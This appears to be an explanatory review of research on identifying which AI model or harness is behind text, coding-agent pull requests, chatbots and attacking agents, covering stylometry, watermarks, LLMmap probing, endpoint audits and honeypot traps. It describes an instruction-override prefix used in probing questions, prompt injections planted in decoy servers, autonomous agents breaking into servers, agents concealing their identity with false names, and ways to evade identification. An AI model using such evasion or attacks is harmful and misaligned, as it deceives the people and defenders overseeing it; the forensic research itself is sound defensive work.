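
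If the garden shop received 50 emails written by Claude and 50 by Kimi K3, Fable 5.2 would probably label about 95 of the 100 as Claude, and only a little over half of those labels would be right. For the emails wrongly labelled as Claude, the shop would ask Anthropic for records that Anthropic does not have.

Fable 5.2 correctly named the exact model for one of 1,792 texts written by models released in 2026, compared with 64% of texts written by three models released before mid-2025. It usually mistook the 2026 models for older ones from the same company, presumably because it had seen little or no text written by the newer models.

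### Ordinary conversation

Someone talking to an agent can collect more text by keeping the conversation going. White, Jafari and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *Black-Box Forensics for Conversational LLM Agents*, built a "detective" agent that chats about everyday subjects such as customer service problems. It avoids trick questions because a person monitoring the other agent might notice them, although scripted questions can reveal more. A classifier using word counts, character sequences and measures of style identified the model behind these conversations 98% of the time. It distinguished GPT-OSS-20B from the larger GPT-OSS-120B with 95% accuracy.

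The six candidates were those two, Llama 3.1 8B, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-nano. All are small or dated by the standards of late 2026, and the correct model was always among the candidates. Desai and colleagues' results suggest that the leading companies' current models still write differently enough to be told apart. They give much less reason to expect 98% when the candidates include several recent versions from one company, or a model that imitates another.

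### Linking two conversations

An agent's maker normally gives the model a system prompt, hidden instructions that set its role and manner. White and colleagues tested whether software could tell if two conversations came from the same model with the same system prompt. This kind of linking requires no samples from the agent in advance. They trained a language model to read two conversations together and score how likely they were to match, using 15 system prompts for training and five new ones for the test. Both conversations in each test pair used the same model and covered the same topic, so only the system prompt could differ.

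The AUC was 0.77 with one conversation from each agent, 0.83 with five and 0.94 with 50. Simply counting the words the two conversations shared gave 0.59. Having another model paraphrase every message lowered the AUC by about 0.10, but ten pairs of paraphrased conversations still gave 0.94 in a test on one of the models.

An AUC of 0.77 is too low for sorting a large collection of conversations. A hundred conversations make 4,950 pairs, so a cut-off that wrongly linked 5% of unrelated pairs could produce nearly 250 false links. The number of true links it would find is unclear because White and colleagues give conflicting figures: 37% of matches at a false-alarm rate of 9.5% in one place, and 46% at 5% in another.

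They also tried the method on five airlines' customer service assistants. They replaced the airlines' names, destinations and flight details and dropped the opening messages, so that the software could not use them to identify the airline. The AUC was 0.87, rising to 0.93 when they combined many comparisons. These assistants probably differ in more than their instructions, since each airline has its own policies and may use its own model, so this was an easier task than the laboratory one.

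The scammer test used 411 conversations between a simulated victim and suspected scammers on Bluesky, Truth Social and WhatsApp. The AUC was 0.96 on the raw messages, but much of that came from scammers who sent the same lines to several victims. Without the repeated messages it was 0.81 (the paper's introduction gives 0.87, which doesn't match its results). Investigators can still use repeated lines as evidence. The more serious limitation is that a "match" meant two conversations with the same account, so the test does not show that the software can connect two accounts run by one gang, which is what an investigator would most want. White and colleagues also could not check which model, if any, was writing the scammers' messages.

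Even a correct link may not lead to one operator, since all of Errand's customers share its system prompt.

If the operator writes some of the messages, the writing may identify them. Desai and colleagues found that Fable 5.2 could name the account behind 31% of recent Reddit comments from the comment alone. But this works on people who have already published a lot under one name, which a scammer with a week-old account hasn't done.

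### Coding agents on GitHub

Researchers have studied agents' writing most closely on GitHub, the largest site for sharing software projects. A contributor proposes a change in a pull request, which has a title, a description and one or more commits. Each commit is a saved set of edits with a short message. Some coding agents work from their own labelled accounts. Others work from the developer's account and add a line such as "Co-Authored-By: Claude" to the commit message.

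These labels are easy to miss or remove. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) counted 850,157 commits by Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and found that a search for bot accounts would have caught only 3.3% of them. Users can also change the added line to any text.

*Fingerprinting AI Coding Agents on GitHub* (Ghaleb, 2026) tested whether agents can be recognised from their pull requests. The study took 33,580 pull requests from five agents and measured 41 features of each, including the length of commit messages, the number of bullet points and the density of comments in the code. A classifier using these features identified the agent with an F1 score of 97.2%.

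| Agent | Pull requests | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 21,793 | 0.99 |
| GitHub Copilot | 4,967 | 0.99 |
| Devin | 4,822 | 0.94 |
| Cursor | 1,540 | 0.85 |
| Claude Code | 458 | 0.67 |

The headline figure weights each agent by its number of pull requests, and Codex accounts for 65% of them. Weighting the agents equally (macro F1) would give about 0.89. The classifier missed 43% of Claude Code's pull requests and labelled most of those as Devin's.

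### Does the classifier see the model or the template?

The classifier's most important feature by far was the share of commit messages with more than one line. Writing several lines could be a habit of the model, but an added "Co-Authored-By" line also makes a message longer. In a follow-up on the same pull requests, *AgenTag* (2026), Ghaleb removed those lines, along with the products' links, templates and names, before measuring the messages. The share with several lines dropped from 55% to 2% for Copilot and from 84% to 28% for Devin, so the earlier classifier had partly relied on these signatures.

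Most agents were still recognisable without them. A new classifier that used only the descriptions and commit messages scored a weighted F1 of 0.95, compared with 0.97 with everything included. Claude Code was the exception, and its score fell from 0.72 to 0.45. Claude Code's pull requests had been identified for the dataset by their signature line, so any test that leaves the line in is partly circular.

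The remaining signals still come largely from the product. For example, 97% of Copilot's pull requests begin with a commit called "Initial plan", which looks like a step in Copilot's workflow that would stay the same if GitHub changed the model. The dataset's labels also name products, so neither study could test whether the classifier recognised a model. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026) separated the effects of model and harness by running two models in each of three harnesses, and found that each harness had its own pattern of failures regardless of the model used.

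Models behave differently within the same harness. In *Who Is Behind the Harness?*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) gave 24 models small repair jobs and recorded how each model checked its work and dealt with failed tests. The researchers identified the right model 91 to 99% of the time, but they chose the jobs themselves and collected separate reference samples for each harness. Someone who receives a finished pull request doesn't see the failed tests or the retries.

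Code alone was a weak clue in *AgenTag*, where a classifier given nothing else reached an F1 of 0.59. Laboratory studies have done far better. *I Know Which LLM Wrote Your Code Last Summer* (2025) reports up to 95.4% accuracy in naming the model behind a C program, and *Code Fingerprints* (2026) also found consistent differences among four models in four programming languages. One likely reason for the gap is that the laboratory models wrote code on request, while an agent on GitHub edits somebody else's project and has to fit in with it. Ghaleb's method may also have understated the evidence in the code, since it used only the first 4,000 characters and processed them with general-purpose software.

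A project's maintainers often need to know first whether an agent was involved at all. In *Agent or Human?*, Horikawa, Li and colleagues (2026) removed the signatures from millions of commits and trained detectors to distinguish agents' commits from people's. The best detector reached an AUC of 0.86. Agents had written 5.9% of the test commits, and at that rate only a third of the commits it flagged were known to be theirs. Some of the others may be unsigned agent work, because the researchers had to count every commit without a signature as human.

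The detectors relied mainly on length. In a typical project, Claude Code's messages averaged 73 words and people's averaged 10. When Horikawa and colleagues compared Claude Code's commits only with human ones of similar size, the AUC fell to 0.60, so a developer who asked for short messages and small commits might well avoid detection. Changes to a product can also make detection harder. Detection of Copilot fell from 0.83 to 0.61 within ten months, as fewer of its commits carried a standard template, and later recovered. The worst result came from a word-based detector trained without examples from Claude Code, which scored 0.52 on that agent, barely better than guessing.

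### Watermarks

A provider can also make its text recognisable on purpose. A language model writes by choosing one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and there are usually several good candidates. In a simple watermark, a secret key divides the possible tokens into two halves, with a different division at each step, and the provider's software makes the model slightly more likely to choose from the favoured half. Readers notice nothing, but anyone with the key can count the favoured tokens. If half of all tokens are favoured, the test for a text of T tokens is

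z = (favoured tokens − T/2) / √(T/4)

An unmarked text of 200 tokens should contain about 100 favoured ones. If a 200-token text contains 130, z is 4.2, and about one in 90,000 unmarked texts would score that high by chance.

A watermark is much stronger evidence than frequent use of a word like "certainly", but it needs text that could have been written in more than one way. A delivery address can't carry one because it has only one correct form. Paraphrasing replaces the chosen tokens, and White and colleagues note that it defeats watermarks that have no special defence against it. The watermark may also be lost when the harness turns the model's output into a command. Wang, Xie and colleagues describe attempts to solve this by marking an agent's choice of actions instead of its words.

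Watermarks can identify text only from providers that add them, and usually only those providers can check for them. If the shop's email has no watermark, it may have come from a person, another provider's model or an open-weight model, which its operator can run without watermarking.

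## Can a model be identified by questioning it?

If Errand emails the garden shop about a late delivery, the staff can write back and ask which model they are talking to. The answer would be weak evidence, because Errand's maker may have used the system prompt to tell the model to give a false name or not to discuss the subject, and the model will often comply.

Models also get their own names wrong without being told to lie. *LLMmap* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) found that Microsoft's Phi-3-mini called itself GPT-4 and that Falcon-40B named OpenAI as its maker. This usually results from distillation, in which a model is trained on another model's output, including what that model said about itself. Meta's Llama 3.1 correctly named Meta as its developer, but a version trained further on medical material named OpenAI.

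A model's answer about its identity may also be out of date. Most of its training text was written before the model existed, so unless its developer trains it to give its own name, it has learned only about its predecessors. Even the models that answered correctly usually gave just a family name, such as Llama or Phi. Only one, an early Mistral model, gave its exact version.

Questioning a model repeatedly does not help much. Bhardwaj and Mishra (2025), in *Invisible Traces*, had one model question the target repeatedly while another judged whether the answers revealed its name. This method produced the right name 31.6% of the time. In a similar test, Siposova (2026), in *From Lab to Wild*, let an AI agent choose its own questions. The agent named the exact model behind 3 of 39 ordinary applications. Across all tests, 86% of the agent's guesses were Claude or GPT, although nearly half the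 targets were Llama models.

A model's false answer about its identity can still help identify it if the investigator already knows which models give that answer. For example, Phi-3-mini calls itself GPT-4, but the larger Phi-3-medium calls itself Phi, so asking a model its name distinguishes the two.

### LLMmap's eight questions

LLMmap sends every target the same eight questions and compares the answers with those of known models. A good question gets different answers from different models, but much the same answer from one model whatever its system prompt. Pasquini and colleagues wrote about 50 candidate questions and used a program to pick first the one that identified models best by itself, then the one that improved accuracy most when added to the first, and so on. Accuracy levelled off after eight questions.

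| Question | What the answer reveals |
|---|---|
| Who created you?* | A maker's name, true or false |
| How do I build a bomb? | The wording of the refusal |
| How large is your training dataset? | Often an invented but characteristic figure |
| True or false: is climate change a pressing issue? | How the model handles a controversial subject |
| What is your data cutoff date? | Sometimes a correct date |
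| Which language model are you exactly?* | A model's name, true or false |
| A greeting in French, English and Spanish | The language of the reply |
| Is 9/11 real?* | How the model handles a controversial subject |

The questions marked with an asterisk follow a jumble of closing brackets and an order to ignore all earlier instructions, which weakens the system prompt's influence. In the researchers' example, adding this prefix to the question about the model's creator raised accuracy by 4%.

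LLMmap then uses an embedding model, which gives texts with similar meanings similar lists of numbers, to convert each question and its answer into a list. A small neural network combines the eight lists into a single list of 384 numbers, the signature. The researchers trained this network on pairs of signatures so that signatures from the same model would be close together and those from different models would be far apart.

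The last step is to compare the signature with templates, the stored signatures of known models, and choose the closest by cosine similarity. To add a new model, a user asks it the eight questions, preferably under several system prompts, and stores the average signature. The network does not need retraining.

Pasquini and colleagues tested LLMmap on 42 model versions in simulated applications, using system prompts that were not in its training data. The closed-set version, which doesn't use templates, was right 95.3% of the time, and about 90% after only three questions. Guessing would be right 2.4% of the time. The template version was right 91% of the time, or 81% for models that had a stored template but were not in the training data. The 81% figure is the most relevant to later use, since new models keep appearing. An additional classifier for detecting models with no template was right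 82% of the time on a test where guessing would give 50%.

An application can partly hide which model it uses by filtering the model's answers. The researchers built a filter that replaced answers containing a model's name or a refusal with another model's answers, which cut LLMmap's accuracy by more than half. But accuracy recovered when they switched to other kinds of question, and could reach 90% even with 30 everyday requests picked at random, such as asking for a film recommendation.

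### What happens inside real applications?

Later tests of LLMmap have found much lower accuracy. Bhardwaj and Mishra tested it with 60 new system prompts and got about 75% accuracy. They raised this to 86.5% by adding a classifier that analyzed the model's ordinary replies, much as the stylometry methods do.

Siposova tested the template version on a customer service chatbot, an email assistant and a research assistant, each running on 13 models in turn. That gave 39 tests for each of four set-ups:

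| Set-up | Exact model named | At least the right family or vendor |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 24 | 34 |
| Ordinary agent with tools | 20 | 34 |
| Agent told to reply in German | 15 | 23 |
| Agent with hardened instructions | 7 | 19 |

The hardened instructions told the agent to refuse to identify itself, use a rigid format and call a tool on every turn. After correction for multiple comparisons, results for this set-up were clearly worse than for the bare model or the ordinary agent, but the drop from the bare model to the ordinary agent could be chance. Siposova works for Lasso Security, which tests and protects customers' AI systems and so has an interest in the subject seeming urgent. However, the results show a standard testing tool failing, which does not reflect especially well on the company's trade.

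With the bare model and the ordinary agent, an investigator could recognise doubtful matches, because correct matches tended to lie closer to their template than wrong ones. This difference disappeared in German or with hardened instructions. Someone using LLMmap on a guarded agent would therefore get mostly wrong names, with no sign of which to distrust.

Coding agents cause similar problems. In *Who Is Behind the Harness?*, Wang and colleagues ran LLMmap on 24 models inside three coding harnesses, and it identified the correct model 45 to 57% of the time. When they included models for which LLMmap had no template, it misclassified at least 90% of them as known models. The researchers were promoting a rival method and had little reason to get the best results from LLMmap, but their results agree with Siposova's.

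### Questions built from the target's own answers

If a garden shop asked Errand how to build a bomb, the question would look very odd, and many services would block it. In *AdaptPrint*, Li, Zhang and Meng (2026) ran LLMmap's eight questions through widely used safety filters. One filter flagged four of them as attempts to break the model's rules. Another, which checks whether a question suits the service, rejected the question in 133 of 144 cases.

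AdaptPrint instead has an auxiliary model write a question on the service's own subject. For Errand, the question might be how a customer should choose a trimmer if they have a tall hawthorn hedge, no outdoor socket and a weak shoulder. The question should lead to one line of reasoning, so that a model answers it in much the same way each time, but leave room for different models to word their answers differently.

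The program asks Errand and every candidate model this question and compares their answers. Next, it cuts Errand's answer at three points and asks each candidate to continue from there, to see which comes closest to what Errand wrote. Finally, the auxiliary model writes a follow-up question based on Errand's answer. Errand and the candidates all receive this question along with the conversation so far.

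Giving the candidates Errand's answer helps because that answer reflects the hidden system prompt. A candidate that continues it starts from nearly the same position as Errand's model, even if the investigator doesn't know the prompt. In a preliminary test with four models, each generally assigned its own earlier answers a higher probability than the other models did.

The similarity score gives equal weight to meaning, which an embedding model measures, and to wording. For wording, AdaptPrint calculates

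overlap = short sequences in both answers / distinct short sequences in either answer

If two answers have 60 sequences each and share 20, they contain 100 distinct sequences, so their overlap is 20/100, or 0.2. This measure penalises long-winded models. AdaptPrint often failed to identify MiMo-V2.5, whose answers were much longer than necessary.

Li and colleagues tested AdaptPrint on 12 target models under 18 system prompts, with 27 candidate models to choose from. Its accuracy was 56 to 66% after one initial question and 80.6% after three, at an average cost of about four cents per target. The right model was among its top five guesses 92.1% of the time. LLMmap scored 36.6% on the same test, but it had reference answers from only one general system prompt, and its designers meant it to learn from many. When the methods could learn from answers under the other prompts and had 12 models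 to choose from, LLMmap's accuracy rose to 57.4% and AdaptPrint's to 87.0%.

Most of the candidates were small or old models, such as GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 8B, and the only live service in the study was a chatbot whose model was already public. AdaptPrint also assumes that a single model answers throughout. Bhardwaj and Mishra point out that a service may send easy requests to a cheap model and hard ones to a better model, or have one model rewrite another's output. Naming a single model would then be wrong for part of the conversation.

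### Setting tasks for an agent

An agent's actions can be tested as well as its words. In *AgentTrace*, Zhao, Wu and Zhang (2026) gave agents awkward strings, such as an order number with an invisible character in the middle, and told them to copy each one exactly into a tool's input. Models split text into tokens differently, and some splits make such strings hard to reproduce. The tools accepted only correct input, so a small mistake caused an error, which the agent then tried to fix.

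How a model corrected its mistakes was the best evidence of its identity. Llama 3 8B and Llama 3 70B divide text in the same way, and both made the same first mistake on one string, a stray line break. The smaller model then tended to cut the string short and fail again, while the larger one more often rewrote the line break in a form the tool would accept.

AgentTrace treats the repairs as a Markov chain, in which the chance of each step depends only on the step before it. For model M, first result E and repairs r₁, r₂ and so on, the probability is

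P(E | M) × P(r₁ | E, M) × P(r₂ | r₁, E, M) × …

The program estimates these probabilities from earlier tests of each model. It then combines the evidence from all the strings, adjusting for the length of each repair sequence, and names the model that fits best.

With 50 strings, AgentTrace identified the right one of six models 96.0% of the time, although the researchers had told the other five to pose as GPT-4o. Ten strings gave 92.8% and one gave 65.2%. The order of the repairs mattered a great deal, and ignoring it gave 77.0%. All six models date from 2024, and the method needs a harness that reports errors and lets the agent retry. Software that cleaned up the strings automatically would remove much of the evidence. If the garden shop offered agents an ordering interface, it could set tasks like these, but it would not see errors that the harness caught before sending the order.

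LIDAR, Wang and colleagues' own method, uses more natural tasks and newer models, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. It gives a coding agent three small repair jobs, each in two versions:

| What LIDAR examines | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Checking its work | The agent decides whether to test its repair | The instructions require a test |
| Recovering from failure | The tests run normally | The first test run fails with a temporary error |
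| Resolving a conflict | The tests agree with the instructions | One test contradicts them |

The six runs give 272 measurements, such as whether the agent tested its last edit or investigated a failure before trying again. In one example, DeepSeek V4-Pro edited the file and stopped, Kimi K2.7 read the file again, and MiniMax M3 ran the tests. The conflict job contributed most, and leaving it out lowered accuracy by about seven percentage points.

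LIDAR's reported accuracy of 91 to 99% came from a closed-set test, in which every target was a model in its records. When the targets also included unrecorded models, it correctly identified 71 to 76% of the recorded ones and misidentified 12 to 15% of the unrecorded ones as recorded models. In *Say Shibboleth*, Pasquini and colleagues describe LIDAR as covering 36 models and two harnesses, rather than 24 models and three harnesses, probably because they read a different version of the study.

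LIDAR requires the investigator to run the harness and record everything it does, and Wang and colleagues did not test the method on an unknown harness. The garden shop therefore can't use it. It is much better suited to Errand's maker, who may want to know whether a provider is really supplying the model it advertises.

### Is the provider serving the right model?

A company that pays for one model may receive a different one, or a cheaper version of the same one. If Errand's maker bought access through a reseller, it could honestly but wrongly tell the shop that GPT-5.4 had chosen the trimmer.

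Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, check this by comparing two sets of replies to the same prompts. One set comes from the provider's endpoint, the address where customers reach the model, and the other from a genuine copy. The test measures how often two replies have the same character in the same position, and calculates

distance = average match within the genuine set + average match within the endpoint's set − 2 × average match between the sets

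If the averages are 0.24, 0.30 and 0.22, the distance is 0.24 + 0.30 − 2 × 0.22 = 0.10. Two sets from the same model should give a distance near zero. To see whether 0.10 could be due to chance, the tester can repeatedly shuffle all the replies into two new sets and count how often the distance is at least 0.10.

In trials with known changes, a test using ten replies to each of 25 prompts detected compressed or watermarked models about 77% of the time. It caught nearly every swap between different models, but only about three quarters of swaps between some closely related Llama models.

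Gao and colleagues then audited 31 endpoints from nine companies that offered Meta's Llama models in summer 2024, and 11 failed. All four of Perplexity's endpoints failed, as did three of Amazon's. Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B differed from the original about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo did. A failure shows that an endpoint's replies differ from those of Meta's published model, but not why. Perplexity's replies were less varied than they should have been, which could equally be the result of a changed setting or a different model. Liang co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed, but the researchers did not share the work with any of the companies before publishing it.

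A later audit, *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), examined "shadow APIs", unofficial services that resell access to well-known models, and found that model substitution was widespread among those it audited. Three of them charged between 36% and 52% of the official price. The study recommends buying from the official provider and checking any other seller with LLMmap and other tests. LLMmap is better suited to this than to identifying guarded agents, because the auditor can question the model directly and compare its answers with those from the official service.

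Statistical tests now also need fewer replies from the endpoint. *DiFR* (2025) describes one that takes a single reply per prompt and ranks it against about 100 replies from a genuine copy of the model. If the models are the same, every rank should be equally likely.

A provider may also swap the model for only some requests, which no single reply would reveal. *API-TAIL* (2026) looks for individual replies that the advertised model would be very unlikely to produce. Honest providers also run the same model with different settings, so the researchers first tested the method on 26 honest endpoints, where it raised false alarms in at most 6.9% of audits. When another model answered 10% of the requests, an audit of 200 requests detected the swap at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 test settings. Each audit cost less than 16 cents in fees.

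API-TAIL needs a copy of the advertised model to calculate how likely each reply is, so outsiders cannot use it to check a reseller of GPT or Claude. For those models, an auditor has to rely on samples from the official service, which may change without notice. A dishonest provider that recognised an audit could also send the auditor's requests to the genuine model and everyone else's to a cheaper one. Wang and colleagues did not test LIDAR against this trick, and ruling it out would probably take evidence from the provider's own computers.

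## Can the target of an attack identify the attacking model?

Someone who buys access to a model can test it with questions, but the victim of an attack usually can't question the attacker's model. If an AI agent broke into an online shop's server, the shop would have only the requests and commands recorded there as evidence.

Even extensive logs may not reveal the model. In July 2026, an autonomous agent system broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and left more than 17,000 events in the logs. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) suggested that the attacker had used a harness built for security research, but the company did not know which model was behind the attack. Five days later, OpenAI identified the models as its own, according to SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model*.

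Defenders decide what an attacker finds on their machines, so they can set up a honeypot that makes different attackers behave in recognisably different ways.

### The first honeypots for AI agents

In *LLM Agent Honeypot*, Reworr and Volkov (2024) investigated whether AI agents were attacking servers at all. They ran decoy servers at ten internet addresses, some with domain names that suggested government systems. The decoys accepted connections over SSH, the usual way to log in to a remote machine and type commands.

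The researchers hid prompt injections in the decoys' responses. For example, when a visitor asked which operating system a server ran, the reply also mentioned a secret command that needed the name of the first US president. An ordinary attack script would not understand this. A person would, but would need several seconds to read it and type an answer, while the researchers' own GPT-4o agents typically replied within 1.7 seconds. A visitor that answered correctly and quickly was therefore probably a language model. Speed alone would have been weak evidence because most scripts were just as fast.

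In about three months, the decoys recorded 8,130,731 attempts, and only eight looked like possible AI agents. One of the eight often took more than ten seconds between commands, so Reworr and Volkov thought it was probably a person who had followed the injected instructions. Reworr's *Hunting for AI Hackers LLM Agent Honeypot* counted one visitor that passed both tests. By December 2025, the project's public dashboard, Palisade Research's *LLM Agent Honeypot*, showed 16.6 million interactions and 14 possible agents, three of which had also answered quickly enough. The 14 came from seven addresses, and two nearly identical addresses accounted for six of them, so there may have been fewer than 14 attackers.

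These counts almost certainly miss some agents. An agent that ignored the hidden message would have looked like a script, and one sent to attack a well-defended target had no reason to visit a weak server. The latest count is also a year old. The method could detect an agent but not identify its model. The researchers tried to extract the system prompt from a fast visitor but failed.

### Recognising a model from its commands

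Trace, a later system by Ediga and Chattopadhyay, tries to identify an attacking model from the shell commands it types on a honeypot. In *Say Shibboleth*, Pasquini and colleagues report that Trace named the right model family in 98% of sessions.

That was a closed-set test with only seven models. The training and testing sessions all came from a single exercise, modelled on hacking contests, in which every agent attacked the same target. Lugoloobi and colleagues' classifier for browsing agents did much worse when the task changed, and Trace could have the same weakness. The test also included only one model from each family, so it does not show that a different Claude or GPT version would type similar commands. Trace is not designed to identify the harness.

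### Decoys that ask for information

Pasquini and colleagues use decoys, which they call shibboleth traps, that contain something an attacker wants but release it only to visitors who first supply useful information. The name comes from a story in the Book of Judges, in which how people pronounced the word "shibboleth" revealed where they came from.

One trap imitates a server that uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tools. It offers keys and passwords for the computer systems of electricity substations. A visitor has to enter the name of its model to open a session, and then write an entry for the operators' log, a risk assessment and a note on how to undo the planned change. Companies with strict security rules often require paperwork like this, so an agent has little reason to be suspicious. The garden shop could build a similar decoy that offered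 its payment system's password to any visitor that named its model and explained in a paragraph why it needed access.

A good trap asks for something that different attackers fill in differently. The researchers express this as a number from 0 to 1:

δ = average of TV(A, B) over all pairs of different attackers A and B

TV, the total variation distance, measures how much two attackers' entries differ. It is half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities for each possible entry. Suppose that in a field for the purpose of a visit, model A enters "maintenance" 70% of the time and "audit" 30%, while model B enters them 20% and 80% of the time. The distance is ½ × (0.5 + 0.5) = 0.5. δ would be 0 if all attackers always made the same entry, and 1 if no two attackers ever did.

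Nobody can calculate this for free text, because there are too many possible entries. The estimate came from having an AI model try to sort recorded attacks by attacker. Claude Opus 5 designed and revised the traps over several rounds of simulated attacks, using the sorting results and interviews with the attacking agents about what they had thought of the decoy.

The traps obtained names far more reliably than prompt injections did. In a direct comparison with five models, the MCP trap got the agent's true model name in 14 of 15 runs, while an injection asking for the same information got it in none of 30. All the agents facing the injection recognised it during the attack, and in 12 of the 21 runs analysed for this, the agent went on to call the server a trap. In the nine comparable runs with the ordinary MCP trap, no agent treated the request for a name as hostile while attacking, though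 two mentioned it when questioned afterwards. The researchers excluded 20 runs from this analysis because the agents had looked up the decoy's network name, which contained the word "trap".

Dell'Omo and Voltani (2026), in *Stinging the Swarm*, found a similar difference with a decoy industrial controller. In a preliminary study with 360 agents, no agents in three of the four groups disclosed anything genuine when asked directly. When the requests were disguised as work on the device, such as a diagnostic form, 48 to 98% of the agents answered, depending on the group.

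An answer on a form may still be false. In Dell'Omo and Voltani's main experiment, 2,400 agents attacked the controller, and those that filled in the form gave invented employers such as "ABC Corporation". The researchers consider the software field more trustworthy, because the agents consistently named pymodbus, a Python library for communicating with industrial equipment. But the agents named it in nine different ways, with various version numbers, so the model may have guessed some of the details. All 2,400 agents ran on the same model, so the experiment could not test whether the forms would distinguish one model from another.

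### Why agents give other models' names

Pasquini and colleagues tested their traps on 15 models, including Kimi K3, Grok 4.6, several versions of DeepSeek, Qwen and GLM, and Claude Opus 5. Claude Opus 5 ran in Claude Code, and the other 14 ran in three harnesses (Hermes Agent, OpenClaw and OpenCode). In each run, the agent had one of seven tasks, such as finding weaknesses, copying sensitive data or working out what access to the server would be worth.

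At least one false model name appeared in 32% of the runs, although nobody had told these agents to lie. On the MCP trap, 13 of the 15 models identified themselves as Claude 3.5 Sonnet at some point, and 12 identified themselves as GPT-4o. The researchers suggest that these names are common in training data, or that some models picked them up through distillation. Some agents also tried to guess what to enter in the model-name field, as if it were a password. In one run, Grok 4.6 tried 123 times to open a session, using 69 different strings, one of which was its true name.

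The false names were fairly predictable. Almost all were retired models, company names without a model, or placeholders such as "x". Only about 1% of all the names given belonged to another of the 15 models, mostly because GLM-5.3-Flash sometimes shortened its name to GLM-5.3.

The researchers therefore compiled a list of common false names before the evaluation. From each agent's answers, they take the first one that has the right format, names a language model and is not on the list. The traps also reject many false names immediately, which prompts the agent to try again.

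In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 first named six old models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and the trap rejected them all. The seventh name was Claude Sonnet 5, which the trap accepted, and the eighth was an old Claude model. The rule picks the seventh. Across all runs, it identified the right model 89% of the time, compared with 76% for accepting the first answer. The rule was right in all but one of the runs in which the agent gave its true name at any point.

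The rule needs no earlier recordings of the model, so a defender can use it to name a model they have never seen. But the list of false names will need regular updates, because in a few years models may claim to be Claude Opus 5 as often as they now claim to be GPT-4o.

### What the writing adds

When an agent gives no believable name, the researchers try to identify it from its writing. In one run, Kimi K3 called itself Gemini 1.5 Pro, so the only evidence was the log entry and other notes it wrote for the trap. A stylometric classifier compares this text with samples from known models. A defender needs to record only a few simulated attacks with a new model to add it.

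The table shows how often each method identified the right model from 15 candidates. Random guessing would be right about 7% of the time. The "change desk" is a decoy office that approves equipment changes. Agents reach it through Agent2Agent, a standard for messages between agents. The SSH trap includes no writing task.

| Trap | Declared name | Writing alone | Name, or writing if there is no valid name |
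|---|---|---|---|
| MCP server | 88% | 45% | 91% |
| Change desk | 90% | 54% | 92% |
| SSH server | 84% | – | – |

Matching on writing alone identified the correct model about half the time, and the true model was among the three best matches in 67% of runs on the MCP trap and 78% on the change desk. Some models were much easier to recognise than others, with Grok 4.6 identified in 81% of its runs and GLM-5.3 in only 21%. The task was difficult partly because a log entry about a substation leaves little room for style. Runs in which the agent wrote nothing also counted as failures.

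Adding the writing raised accuracy by only two or three percentage points, so the 92% depends mostly on agents telling the truth at least once. The writing helped most with models that seldom gave a valid name. Accuracy for Hy3 rose from 69% to 79%.

The researchers also tested the writing classifier on harnesses and tasks not seen in training. With a new harness, accuracy fell by no more than four points, to 41% on the MCP trap and 51% on the change desk. Identification by clicks and timing transferred much worse between harnesses in the study of browsing agents. A new task made no difference on the change desk but lowered accuracy on the MCP trap from 45% to 36%. The combined method stayed between 90% and 92% in all these tests, mainly because the rule for declared names needs no training and so does not depend on the task or the harness.

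### How a harness gives itself away

Agents often name their harness too, and did so correctly in 85% of runs on the change desk and 81% on the SSH server. A fourth trap identifies the harness from how it handles the model's work, so the agent doesn't have to name it.

This trap imitates a system for updating a group of remote computers. Its log contains three leaked credentials, any of which gives access to more of the system. Some harnesses hide parts of a password or key before they show the text to the model, and they differ in what they hide:

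| Credential in the log | Hermes Agent | OpenClaw | OpenCode | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Password inside a web address | Shown | Partly hidden | Shown | Shown |
| Signed key in two parts | Partly hidden | Shown | Shown | Shown |
| Signed key in three parts | Partly hidden | Partly hidden | Shown | Shown |

The trap cannot record what the harness shows the model, but it can record which credential the agent tries to use. If the agent sends the complete three-part key, the harness is probably OpenCode or Claude Code. If it sends a shortened key, where and how the key was cut can show which harness shortened it. Every harness shows the model at least one credential in full, so the attack can continue and produce more evidence.

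Time limits provide another clue. The trap waits 150 seconds before answering one request that looks like it should finish at once. Some harnesses stop the command when their time limit runs out. Others leave it running and let the model do other work, which the trap can detect if a new request arrives while the old one is still open.

The last clue is whether the harness runs several actions at the same time or one after another. The trap's instructions tell the agent to check each computer that failed to update, and a model will often output calls for four checks in one step. The requests overlap if the harness runs the checks at the same time. Otherwise, it sends each request only after the previous one has been answered.

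Pasquini and colleagues read the source code of about twenty harnesses, then wrote their rules before the test. With six models running in four harnesses, the rules identified the right harness in 92% of runs. Accuracy ranged from 87% for Hermes Agent and OpenClaw to 96% for Claude Code.

In 44% of the runs, the evidence settled the question firmly, and the rules were right in all of them. The other correct answers relied on weaker signs that could have come from the model rather than the harness. For example, if four checks arrive one after another, the harness may have queued them, or the model may have requested them one at a time. Two of the errors came from this kind of evidence, and several others came from attacks that ended after a handful of requests. The result for Claude Code is also hard to interpret. Claude Opus 5 was the only model tested in Claude Code and wasn't tested in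 any other harness, so some of what looks like Claude Code's behaviour may be the model's.

### What happens when an agent hides its model?

An attacker who knows about these traps has a reason to lie, so the researchers instructed six models on the change desk to conceal their identity and give a false name. The models gave the false name in 92% of runs. The accuracy of identifying models by their declared names fell from 95% to 8%, while the accuracy of identifying them by their writing fell only from 81% to 77%.

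The combined method's accuracy also fell to 8%, because it accepts any valid name an agent gives. The researchers suggest accepting a name only if they already have writing samples from that model, and otherwise relying on the text. This raised accuracy to 79%. However, the test favored this remedy, because none of the false names belonged to a model they had samples from. The defender also could no longer use declared names to identify an unfamiliar model, which is one of their main benefits.

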